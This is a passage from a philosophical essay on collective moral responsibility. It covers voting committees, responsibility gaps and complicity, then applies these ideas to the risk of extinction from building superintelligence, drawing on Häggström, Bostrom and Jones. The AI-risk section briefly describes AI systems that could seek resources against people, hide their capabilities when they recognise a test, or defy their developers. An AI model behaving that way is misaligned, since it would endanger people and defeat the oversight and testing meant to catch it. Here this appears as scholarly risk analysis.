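A joint alternative is a combination of acts that several people could perform together, though none could achieve its result alone. Disposing of all the solvent safely was a joint alternative for Alice, Bill and Cecil, and it would have saved the fish.

A group can have a joint alternative that is certainly safe even when no member has a safe alternative of her own. Suppose Alice does know about Bill and Cecil, and thinks each has an independent 50% chance of pouring his solvent into the lake. If she pours hers, the fish die unless both men hold back, so they have a 75% chance of dying. If she doesn't, the fish die only if both men pour, so the chance is 25%. The responsibility principle does not apply to her, because not pouring still leaves a 25% risk. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, however, δ is 0.5, so she is substantially blameworthy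 if safe disposal is cheap.

If Alice is sure that both men will pour, she is like the sniper who is certain that the other sniper will fire, and Beckers's definition still makes her responsible. Björnsson is less certain, because he thinks she could be cleared of responsibility if she knew her solvent would make no difference, unless people have a duty to do their part even when others do not.

Sometimes nobody is able to bring about a joint alternative. Petersson imagines a country whose people could overthrow a brutal regime if most of them rose up together, but the regime restricts communication so severely that nobody can start a revolt. In one sense the people could have overthrown it, since they would have succeeded if they had acted together. Petersson thinks it would still be a mistake to hold them responsible, individually or collectively.

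Joseph Metz argues that if a group is able to prevent a harm, we can say that its members could have acted together. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ability is not enough, because the group must also have been morally expected to act. Violetta Igneski thinks a group has a duty to prevent a harm if it can do so and its members know, or should know, that it can.

Petersson seems right about the revolt, but Alice, Bill and Cecil couldn't have coordinated either, since they didn't know about each other. They didn't need to. Each could have disposed of the solvent safely without help and already had a good reason to, and the fish would have survived if all three had done so. A citizen who revolts alone, by contrast, achieves nothing and may be killed, so she has little reason to act unless she can expect others to join her.

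The fact that people could have avoided an outcome together is therefore not enough to count against them. It does count against them if somebody could have brought them together, or if each had sufficient reason to do her part whatever the others did. Full common knowledge is not necessary. For example, somebody who finds the man under the girder can shout for help without knowing who is near, and a walker who hears cries from a well can go and look.

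The larger the group, up to humanity as a whole, the less plausible it is that all its members could have known what they might do together. Petersson mentions shepherds in a remote part of the country who know nothing about political organisation and says it would be absurd to blame them for not joining a revolt. But in a more realistic version of the case, some citizens could persuade others to join them, and he holds those citizens individually responsible for not trying. The responsibility principle does not cover them, because trying to start a revolt was not certain to end the regime. Any case for blaming them has to depend on how likely they were to succeed and how much they would have had to risk.

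## If a group is responsible, what is each member responsible for?

Nora, Omar and Priya are the only directors of the water company, and all three know that quick clearing carries a 1% risk of a flood and slow clearing carries none. They decide by majority vote in a secret ballot. All three vote for the quick method, and the village floods.

The company knew about the risk and had a safe alternative, so under the responsibility principle it has to answer for the flood. It is less clear what each director has to answer for. If Nora, Omar or Priya alone had voted for the slow method, the quick one would still have won by 2 to 1. Any two of them could have secured the slow method by voting for it together. If voting was all they could do, the principle does not apply to them as individuals.

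### What one vote can do

Under a simple test, a person is responsible only if she could have prevented the outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a strict version that requires her to have been able, at some point, to guarantee the opposite result whatever the others did. None of the directors was ever able to do this, so nobody is responsible under this test.

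Under a more lenient version, a member is responsible if changing only their vote would have changed the result. This also clears everybody when the vote is 3 to 0, but it makes both members of the majority responsible when the vote is 2 to 1. So when Priya adds a third vote for the quick method, she frees Nora and Omar from responsibility as well as herself. It is hard to believe that extra support for a dangerous plan could do that.

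Under the NESS test, by contrast, all three votes caused the decision, because any two were enough, just as any two of the walkers could have freed the jogger. Braham and van Hees would hold each director responsible, because she could reasonably have voted for the slow method, and that vote would not have been a cause of choosing the quick one.

If Priya had voted against the quick method, her vote would not have caused the flood, but she might still bear some responsibility. Braham and van Hees point out that a committee member who opposed a decision may be responsible for it if the vote could not have happened unless he agreed to take part. Suppose the company's rules require all three directors to be present. Each of them could have blocked the quick method by staying away. If nobody else could have approved it, the responsibility principle applies to each of them.

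### Procedures that leave a gap

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as a situation in which several people's actions lead to an outcome but none of them is responsible for it. Others call this a responsibility gap. In one example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each is responsible for where she went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had an option that would have made it less likely.

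Philosophers dispute whether committees produce responsibility voids, which are outcomes for which no individual member is responsible. In Pettit's example, three employees vote on three separate questions, and if the majority's answers decide the matter, they get a pay cut that all three opposed. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that each voter can point to her own consistent votes and deny responsibility for the result. Pettit agrees that only the group is to blame.

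Braham and van Hees reply that this depends on whether members may vote dishonestly. An employee who voted no on all three questions could never have helped to cause the pay cut. All three employees are therefore responsible if it is reasonable to ask them to vote that way, but none is if they must say what they believe. Braham and van Hees are more reluctant to expect dishonest votes from experts chosen for their knowledge than from people who disagree about values or interests. Duijf and Van De Putte investigate whether voids can arise even when members may vote dishonestly. They use a different test, based on whether a member did what was most effective in preventing the result.

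A group may also avoid voids by making its members responsible for different things, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. Suppose three people on a hiring committee each vote for a different candidate, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice both study social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, but not of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man, but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

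Braham and van Hees prove that, for decisions with at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome. Without a dictator, some combination of actions and expectations would produce a void or fragmentation, but not every vote would. They prefer fragmentation because, after a disaster such as the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility.

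On their account, people can also be responsible for results they opposed. In the 2000 American presidential election, George W. Bush narrowly won Florida and New Hampshire. Braham and van Hees hold Ralph Nader's voters in those states responsible for Bush's victory, because a vote for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. Most of those voters strongly disagreed with Bush, and voting for Gore would have meant not expressing their own views.

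Naumov and Tao consider only yes-or-no decisions and use the stricter test of who could have prevented the result. They prove that a procedure never leaves a responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process goes, at some point one person can secure either answer. It need not be the same person each time.

One half of the proof is simple, because a person who could have secured either answer could have prevented the one that was chosen. The other half starts at the first point where anybody can guarantee an answer. Suppose that Nora can guarantee the slow method but not the quick one. Nobody else can guarantee the quick method at that point, because two people cannot guarantee opposite answers. If Nora then secures the slow method, nobody may ever have the power to prevent it, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

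In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can settle a question or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, but its members are not. It seems right that the dean cannot escape responsibility by delegating, but if the committee votes for something harmful, its members surely bear some responsibility too. Naumov and Tao conclude that anyone who wants to avoid responsibility gaps without a dictator has to consider other forms of responsibility.

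Their theorem assumes that there are only two possible answers. With a third, somebody may be able to prevent any particular answer without being able to force one, so it is possible to have neither a gap nor a dictator. The theorem also assumes that everybody knows what has happened so far. If a man has to choose between two straws without knowing which is short, Naumov and Tao do not hold him responsible for picking the short one, even though he could have avoided it by picking the other. The responsibility principle has a similar knowledge requirement.

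A company that is mainly worried about floods may not need to close every gap. Suppose any director can veto the quick method. Each has a safe alternative of her own, so the responsibility principle applies to all three if they let the plan through. But no director alone can guarantee that the quick method is used, so nobody is responsible for a delay on Naumov and Tao's test. They find the same imbalance in the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers turning keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have stopped it, but nobody is responsible if the President decides not to retaliate. This imbalance would be a serious drawback at the dam if patients could die during a delay.

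### Responsibility for the gap

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask whether somebody can be responsible for a responsibility gap, a case where nobody is responsible for the outcome. In their example, two factories stand beside a river, and 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If the owner of factory A has 20 kg to dump and the owner of factory B has 10 kg, only A's owner can guarantee that the fish survive. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee it. If both then dump, neither is responsible under a test that holds people responsible only for what they could have prevented.

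Suppose A's owner decides first and B's owner sees what he does. If A's owner holds back and B's owner dumps, B's owner is responsible, because he could have saved the fish. If A's owner dumps, neither is responsible, because A's owner could not be sure that B's owner would hold back. But by holding back, A's owner could have made sure that someone would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call him second-order responsible for the death of the fish.

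With three factories that each have 20 kg, it is possible that nobody is responsible even at the second order. If the first owner dumps, he is then third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th order or below if some combination of actions would have avoided the bad result.

Suppose the three directors vote aloud, in the order Nora, Omar, Priya, and all choose the quick method. None of them could have guaranteed the slow method, because Nora needed a second vote, Omar needed Priya's, and Priya voted when the matter was already settled. But Nora and Omar could each have prevented the gap. If either had voted for the slow method, a later voter could have secured it and would have been responsible for not doing so. Nora and Omar are therefore second-order responsible, while Priya is not responsible at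 any order, even though she knew what they knew and voted as they did. If they vote by secret ballot, none of them is responsible at any order, because none could have guaranteed that there would be no gap.

One alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the result. Suppose the first of the three factory owners holds back and the other two dump. Those two could have saved the fish together, so they are responsible as a group. Jiang and Naumov object that this spreads responsibility between them and may let each blame the other. Under second-order responsibility, one person is responsible: the second owner, who could have left the decision entirely to the third. This is useful for anyone who wants a particular person to answer, but he is responsible for the fact that nobody else has to answer for the dead fish, which is different from being responsible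 for the fish themselves.

### Acts that matter only together

Philosophers have tried to explain why an act can be wrong, or make a person accountable, when it seems to make no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the electric current to every victim. Nobody can feel the difference one press makes, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit thinks an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

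This explains why Nora should not have voted for the quick method. But Parfit has to say whose acts belong to the set, or it could include the acts of people who had nothing to do with the harm. His answer is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. After a 3 to 0 vote, any two directors fit this description, so there are three such pairs and no reason to pick one as the group that did the harm. One could hold every member of every pair responsible, but that comes close to replacing Parfit's test with the NESS test.

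Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), looks at what people intend to do together. Roughly, he holds that a person is accountable for what others do if she intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause, even if she made no difference. The directors meet to reach a decision and vote for the quick method as part of reaching it, so each is accountable for what the board did.

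The strongest objection to Kutz's principle is that many people contribute to a harm without sharing the purpose of those who carry it out. Suppose a contractor hires out the dredger for the quick clearing, knowing about the risk but not caring how the company clears its channel. Kutz's principle may not cover her. Lawson (2013) argues that the principle is too narrow for this reason, and would blame people for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, whether or not they help to cause it. This seems right for the contractor, but it leaves out Alice, Bill and Cecil, who did not know about each other when they polluted the lake. Lawson's view also goes further than the responsibility principle, which requires an agent's act to bring about the outcome.

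Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that such acts do make a difference. An outcome can be more or less secure, depending on how close it is to happening or how far it is from not happening. Reversing a 2 to 1 vote for the quick method would have taken one changed vote, while reversing a 3 to 0 vote would have taken two. Priya's vote therefore made the decision more secure, even though the quick method would have won without it. On this view, the danger to the village gave her a reason to vote the other way. Gunnemyr also proposes that a person is blameworthy for an outcome if and only if her poor quality of will in relation to it was one of its causes. Priya would be blameworthy if she voted as she did because she cared too little about the villagers.

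This account depends on which possibilities count. If the other two directors had been certain to choose the quick method, one could say that there was no relevant possibility of the company working slowly. Gunnemyr restricts the account to a "possibility horizon" that includes both the outcome and its absence, but people may disagree about how wide the horizon should be. Björnsson raises a further problem with a case in which, once two people's solvent is in the lake, a third person's slows the poisoning and makes it slightly less likely to kill the fish. Given what the other two did, each polluter made the fish slightly safer, yet all three still seem responsible for killing them. Gunnemyr could answer that a third polluter still makes the outcome more secure, because two people would now have to act differently to save the fish. But then an act can make an outcome more secure while making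 it less probable, and a defender of the account has to explain why security matters more.

On all of these views, Nora, Omar and Priya are responsible for something. That is a good reason to think a person can be responsible even if they could not have prevented the flood on their own.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

No single director could have stopped the plan, because the others also voted for it. In other cases, nobody else has acted yet, but somebody would take the agent's place if she refused. Arms sellers and companies that build advanced AI use this as an excuse. Jonathan Glover discussed it in a 1975 article, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who thinks nobody should develop chemical or biological weapons but takes a job developing them because somebody else would otherwise take it.

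Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls, emptying the bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits have stolen everybody's lunch. Where harm comes in degrees, Glover counts each of a hundred equal contributions as a hundredth of the harm. This does not answer the excuse of the scientist, whose work may be important but who expects a replacement to do the same work. It also does not fit the directors' decision, because a vote either passes or fails.

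Suppose the company asks an engineer to clear the channel quickly, which has a 1% chance of causing a flood that would drown 200 people. If a colleague would certainly do the work the same way, refusing does not lower the risk. But if there is a 90% chance that the colleague would agree, refusing lowers the chance of a flood from 1% to 0.9% and the expected deaths from 2 to 1.8. A refusal might also encourage others to refuse, or give the directors time to reconsider. The excuse that someone else would have done it is therefore often weaker than it sounds, even for someone who cares only about consequences.

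It can also be stronger than it sounds. If the colleague is careless and would create a 3% risk, the engineer may make the village safer by doing the work herself. This could justify her decision, so she might not be to blame for the flood, though she would still have to explain why she took part.

Even when the excuse is true, it doesn't show that somebody else is responsible. Björnsson imagines that Alice keeps her solvent in a device that will empty it into the lake only if Bill and Cecil don't pour in enough to kill the fish. They pour in enough, so the device never operates. Björnsson thinks Alice is clearly not responsible for the fish's deaths. Similarly, the colleague who would have cleared the channel did not cause the flood. If her willingness excused the engineer, neither of them would be responsible for it.

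The excuse does affect whether the responsibility principle applies. If the colleague might do the work instead, the engineer's refusal might not prevent a flood from quick clearing, so she may have no safe alternative. But she could have avoided being a cause of the flood, and Braham and van Hees treat that as enough, as they did for the sniper who could not save the victim by holding his fire.

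### Many hands

Real organisations also include people who advise on, draft, approve and carry out decisions. Because so many officials contribute to government policies, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980, "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the results. He named this the problem of many hands.

Thompson thought that individual officials should answer for what they themselves did, taking account of what they caused and what excuses they have. He rejected two easier solutions. One puts all the responsibility on the person at the top, even if subordinates hid the danger from her. The other puts it on the organisation or on everybody in it equally, so that a clerk who typed the order is as responsible as the director who gave it.

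A person's role at the water company affects what others could expect of her. A safety officer has a duty to examine the quick method, while an accountant may reasonably leave that to someone else. Responsibility also depends on what each person knew. An engineer who calculated the 1% risk and left it out of her report is more responsible than the directors she misled. If she reported it clearly and they ignored her, they bear most of the responsibility, although she may still have to explain why she did not warn the villagers.

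Power is easier to measure. Suppose Nora thinks Omar and Priya each have an independent 90% chance of voting for the quick method. It then has a 99% chance of winning if she votes for it and an 81% chance if she votes against it, so her vote for it raises the chance of a flood by 0.18 percentage points. Now suppose a safety officer can veto the plan and is sure the directors will approve it. If she lets it through, she raises the chance of a flood by one percentage point. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the officer is more than five times as blameworthy as Nora if their alternatives are equally burdensome.

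But this measure cannot be the only one. As with the two snipers, it falls to zero if Nora is certain that her colleagues will support the quick method. A director could then reduce her blame by sitting on a board full of reckless people. Power is more useful for comparing members with different authority, such as a director and someone with a veto, than for comparing three people who had the same vote and information and made the same choice.

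Braham and van Hees give two reasons to hold people in this position equally responsible. If everybody had the same opportunity to influence the decision, it may be unfair to hold some more responsible than others. Equal responsibility is also harder to evade, because nobody can argue about whose contribution mattered more. These reasons do not apply to a director who voted against the plan, or to one whose colleagues hid the engineer's report from her.

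The three directors can be equally responsible without each bearing a third of the responsibility. Braham and van Hees cite an argument by Zimmerman against treating moral responsibility as a fixed sum to be divided among people. The company may divide the cost of rebuilding the village this way, since the bill has a definite total. But if nine directors had knowingly voted for the quick method, Nora would still owe the villagers as full an explanation as she does now.

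## Do the makers of advanced AI know the risk, and is not building it certainly safe?

Some people who build the most advanced AI systems believe that a future system might kill everyone. But a company that stopped building could not stop its rivals, so it is hard to say which alternatives it has. It is simpler to start by imagining humanity as a single agent deciding whether to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in almost every cognitive task. If humanity built superintelligence and it killed everyone, humanity would be responsible under the principle, provided it knew that this might happen and that not building superintelligence would certainly avoid it.

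### What developers and researchers believe

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) therefore rejects the idea that these companies' leaders are unaware of the danger.

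Amodei has also put the risk of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone, so this is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Some of Amodei's employees have been more specific. In September 2026, the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes two of Coxon's colleagues who responded publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making an AI system's goals fit human ones), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not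 yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

Outside the companies, much of the evidence comes from Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that their median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. According to Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, and these researchers may think differently now.

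All of these numbers are degrees of belief. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so there is no record to calculate a rate from. But the case of Dorfman's arsenic suggests that a person can be responsible without having had good evidence. A developer who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction could not excuse himself by saying the figure was a guess.

Other people think the danger is much smaller or of a different kind. Agents built on large language models are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and carry it out. Newport, a computer scientist, doesn't believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because language models are more limited and uneven than company announcements suggest. He worries instead about a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, few checks on what they do, and days to work unsupervised, because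 these could do enormous harm without being superintelligent.

Amodei distrusts predictions of doom that rest mainly on theory. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about AI behaviour turn out wrong. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei should explain why he expects the mistakes to be in humanity's favour. If AI is as hard to predict as Amodei thinks, that is also a reason to doubt confident predictions that it will be safe.

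If superintelligence could never kill everyone, building it won't make anyone responsible for human extinction. If it can, a builder who sincerely thought it was harmless would lack the knowledge the principle requires, though his ignorance might be his own fault.

If we treat humanity as one agent, the disagreement between sceptics and researchers who see a danger becomes that agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the sceptics are right and there is no danger, and 10% confident in a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, the same as the dam operator's chance of flooding the village.

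### A chance nobody can rule out

Someone who gives no figure may still admit that extinction is possible. Häggström describes an earlier case, in which physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, but their report called for more work. The project went ahead with the test in July 1945 without settling the question. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so the chance that the Manhattan Project physicists were unable to rule out came entirely from their ignorance.

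If "might" covers any chance people cannot rule out, humanity clearly knows that superintelligence might kill everyone. But people who cross a street also cannot rule out starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. Häggström points out that a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

One could instead require a positive reason to think that the outcome could happen, such as a plausible way for it to come about. Häggström's case for taking AI risk seriously has three parts:

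1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
2. People could build one fairly soon.
3. Unless they make sure that its goals fit human ones, it may have very different goals and put them first.

Almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. Häggström supports the third claim with laboratory findings of AI systems behaving in ways their developers had tried to prevent. One can accept all this and still think extinction unlikely, but it gives more reason for concern than crossing a street does. The physicists in 1945 also had a particular mechanism in mind, and later work showed that it could not operate. So a plausible mechanism justifies saying "might" in the sense that there is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the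 danger is real.

Testing cannot yet remove the doubt about whether a model is safe. Häggström notes that developers cannot try every situation a model will meet after release, and that a model able to recognise a test might hide what it can do. Testing also requires running the model inside the company, which is already dangerous if the model is good enough at manipulating people.

### Two per cent at a time

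The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction from AI that they would accept for its benefits. His own is 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own parameter, but thinks the present risk is far above it, in double-digit percentages. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

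He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that one of the first *n* releases does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The total risk is 18% after ten releases, 49.7% after 34, and just over half, 50.7%, after 35. Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so he isn't committed to accepting these totals. For the total over 35 releases to stay at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

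The risks from different releases may not be independent. Suppose every model relies on the same safety method, and there is a 2% chance that the method fails and the first model kills everyone. If the first release goes well, the method works, and later releases add nothing to the 2%. But later models will be more capable, so a method that worked for the first may fail for the tenth.

The precautionary principle is roughly the rule that one should not choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that it does not settle whether to judge AI releases one at a time or all together. Each new system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so someone who considers one release at a time will probably allow it, while someone who considers them all together will probably call for caution. Vredenburgh expects politicians to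 think short-term, as they have about the climate.

If humanity were one agent, it would make all of these decisions and have little excuse for ignoring their combined risk, just as the designers of self-driving cars have to consider more than one journey. The responsibility principle sets no minimum risk, so it also applies when each release is judged separately, even though each decision then looks easier to justify.

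### The taxi and the operation

If nobody builds superintelligence, it cannot kill anyone. Humanity can know this without measuring any risk, just as a driver who stays at home knows that she won't kill a cyclist with her car. Not building it is therefore a safe alternative, but only with respect to the danger from superintelligence itself. A pandemic or a nuclear war could still cause extinction, and people would still die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

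Häggström gives an example in which little is lost by refusing the risk. A family is in a taxi when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström says that any sane passenger would refuse. He compares this to OpenAI's decision whether to release its model GPT-5 and finds three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the AI risk, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike OpenAI, asked the people he would put at risk. Häggström accepts that GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, but thinks that the differences together make restraint even more important. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and no such catastrophe followed, so, like Clara, it has no outcome of this kind to be responsible for.

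Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die at once from the operation but will probably die within months without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. Jack Clark (2026) summarised the argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, so at least one co-founder of Anthropic knows both the risk and this defence of taking it.

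Häggström's driver is like the dam operator who wants to save a day, while Bostrom's patient is more like the operator who has to get water to a hospital. If Bostrom's comparison is right, humanity may have a good reason for taking the risk, but it would still have to give that reason.

Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

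(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

The choice is rarely between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the launch safer. The table gives some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In each row, he assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year.

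| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

These delays are probably too short. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before the launch, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. The average can be 40 years at this lower rate because most people die old.

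The assumed death rate makes a large difference when the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. A year's wait then lowers the risk by two percentage points. If 2.5% of people die during that year, and each would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, those deaths offset the two-point gain, so waiting is hardly worthwhile. At the real death rate, they offset only about 0.6 points. Waiting is then worthwhile for more than six years, until the risk is below 10%, rather than for eight months.

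### Who and what the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive now and explicitly leaves future generations for later work. He adds that his results do not by themselves imply any policy. Häggström finds these caveats insufficient because policymakers may act on the calculation as it stands.

The omission matters a great deal. In earlier work, Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth. A one in a million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. A year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by even one in a hundred million. Häggström himself doubts that anyone should rely on multiplying tiny chances by huge numbers, and he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to stop.

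He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's calculation assumes. He guesses that most would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom agrees that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Some versions of his model allow for this by giving later years less value than earlier ones, which makes the best delays somewhat longer. The best delays would be much longer for people who think that about 70 years is a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly when people expect to spend them ill and alone.

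Superintelligence might also make people richer, and here the case for taking risks is weaker. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% for each year of use, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and *v(c)* the value of a year of life to someone with consumption *c*, measured in years of consumption. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life:

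*g* > δ × *v(c)*

In the United States, *v(c)* is now about 6, so the gain of 0.10 exceeds the loss of 0.06. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, so *v(c)* rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which is higher if extra consumption loses its value more quickly.

| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
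|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 0.12 from the start, and people should not use the AI at all. Jones says both figures are made up, so nobody can use the table to decide how much risk to accept. But it does show that a small change in what people value can turn a one in three chance of extinction from a risk worth taking into a terrible one.

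However, Jones finds that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also lets people live longer, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. The benefits of superintelligence therefore justify a high risk only if it would greatly extend people's lives. People who expect it mainly to make them richer should accept much less risk.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether people would be safe even after a successful AI launch. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves with extinction. Klotz thinks general intelligence itself creates such dangers, so even an AI with the right goals would bring them. One intelligent species is weak evidence for this, but Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years does assume that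 nothing new becomes a major cause of death.

The responsibility principle doesn't imply that humanity would be responsible for the deaths superintelligence would have prevented if humanity chose not to build it. The principle applied to the operator who let the hospital run dry because quick clearing was certain to get the water there. Building superintelligence is not certain to cure anyone and might kill the patients too. Humanity could still be responsible on an account that only compares chances, if building superintelligence would make those deaths less likely.

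### Waiting and narrower systems

Humanity has options between launching advanced AI now and never launching it. Bostrom tends to favour developing it quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before putting it to full use. He expects researchers to make it safer much faster once they have the actual system to study.

Delaying a launch makes it safer but not certainly safe, like slow clearing with a 0.4% chance of a flood. Tests would not remove all the risk either. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 80% of the time, and a system with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time, so a few passes hardly distinguish them. If the launch went wrong after a long, careful wait, humanity would still be responsible under the principle, because it could have chosen not to launch at all.

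But the option of waiting can greatly increase blame. Suppose that launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that a few years' delay would cut this to 5%. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, let N be 100, the cost of never launching 90, and the cost of the delay 10. Launching now is then blameworthy to degree 0.20 × (100 − 90)/100 = 0.02 compared with never launching, and 0.15 × (100 − 10)/100 = 0.135 compared with waiting. The formula takes the higher figure. So even someone who thinks the benefits justify building superintelligence can blame humanity for building it too soon.

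American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. From figures like these, Jones (2025) calculates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would usually be worthwhile, even without counting future generations. He finds exceptions when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Outside those exceptions, taking the risk without spending that much to reduce it would be hard to defend.

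Another option is to keep using less powerful AI. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, along with research that leads towards superintelligence, while letting people go on using existing systems. They admit that this would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian control. They also say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so a limit meant to prevent superintelligence might be too high. A superintelligence that is never built certainly can't kill anyone, but a ban doesn't guarantee that nobody will build one.

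Newport makes an even narrower proposal, that companies stop developing the long-running, unsupervised agents that worry him. He thinks this would cost them almost no revenue. It would prevent the harms those agents might do, but other systems could still become dangerous if he is wrong about the limits of language models.

Bostrom accepts that his patient would have a safer treatment if narrower systems could cure the main diseases of old age. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive now could then expect to live to see it.

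Pausing has its own dangers, and Bostrom lists many. A few, such as countries breaking an agreement by working in secret, could not happen if humanity really were one agent. But even then, the pause might come too early to be useful, faster computers might make progress more sudden when it ended, or a temporary pause might become permanent.

### Asking the passengers

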